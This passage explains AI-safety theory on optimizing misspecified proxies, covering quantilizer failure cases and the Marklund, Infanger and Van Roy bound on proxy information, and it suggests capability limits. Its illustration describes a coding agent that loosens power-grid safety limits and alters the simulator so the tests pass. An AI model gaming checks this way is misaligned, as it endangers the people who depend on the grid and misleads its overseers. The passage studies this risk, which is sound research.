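
None of these guarantees covers an objective outside the error set. Suppose the proxy overstates C by 7 and D by 12. The average hidden cost under γ is then 1.65 instead of 0.4, and the 75/25 mixture earns −1.25 instead of at least 5. A stricter quantilizer does even worse, because D alone earns −2. When high scores come mainly from high hidden costs, drawing from a smaller top fraction makes the agent more likely to pick the worst options.

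A quantilizer can fail even with a better proxy if its cut-off is wrong. If *q* is too large, the agent mostly picks mediocre options, and if *q* is too small, only the overrated ones may remain. Admitting every option whose score is within, say, 20 per cent of the maximum would exclude mediocre options, but in the example it would leave only D.

Designers can instead shape the task so that some safe plan comes close to the top score. If an agent has to make one paperclip, has wire and simple tools, and earns nothing for a second paperclip, many ordinary plans reach the top score. This approach depends on people correctly predicting that such a plan exists and is safe.

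Missing possibilities can make different rules fail in opposite ways. Suppose the agent discovers a rewrite, E, that scores 40 and that engineers never choose. A quantilizer never takes E, even if it is excellent. But if the agent works from a list of suspected flaws that includes none in E, then max-min, minimax regret and the smooth model all choose E with certainty. Before trusting a rule, designers can check what evidence limits the error in each option's score.

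### How much information a proxy needs

If the designers could put enough information into the proxy, the agent could simply maximize it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a minimum for this information when a very capable agent knows its environment and maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes.

One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the best average result of a policy that uses no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the average result when a capable agent maximizes a reward unrelated to those wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants, so the second baseline is usually far lower. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen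 threshold *v* between the two.

To reach the threshold on average, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true objective:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\epsilon}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

Here ε is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of its results. For each outcome, the probability that a capable agent could bring it about is averaged over the possible environments, and *p* is the highest of these averages. The bracket reflects the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* appears because any particular safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designers need a long list of alternatives.

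Marklund and colleagues illustrate the risk with a coding agent that maintains software for a power grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulation tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could patch this flaw once they saw it, but they couldn't list every such flaw beforehand. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that designers might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes.

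The minimum depends heavily on these assumptions. With *v* = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and *p* equal to one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is no obstacle, but meeting the minimum doesn't make a proxy safe. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, or particular outcomes are far harder to bring about.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem assumes the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because if similar outcomes are about equally attainable, the factor 1/*p* stays as large as before. Human preferences probably have more structure than either theorem allows, and the researchers leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

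The bound applies to agents that maximize a reward for outcomes, so it doesn't cover imitation. It also doesn't cover quantilizers, because γ gives the agent information about what people want that doesn't come from the proxy.

When the proxy contains too little information, Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting the agent's capability. Their agent maximizes λ times the proxy reward, minus the relative entropy between its policy and a random choice among the best uninformed policies. They prove that for any nonzero amount of information, some proxy and some positive λ give a better average result than the harmless baseline, provided some of those uninformed policies may turn out better than others.

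Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law, since too much optimization leads to catastrophe while the right amount is useful. The theorem doesn't identify the right λ, and designers who raise it until something goes wrong may find the limit too late. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent question the designers and update the proxy as it works, so that the designers wouldn't have to specify everything in advance. They have not yet shown when this would prevent a catastrophe.
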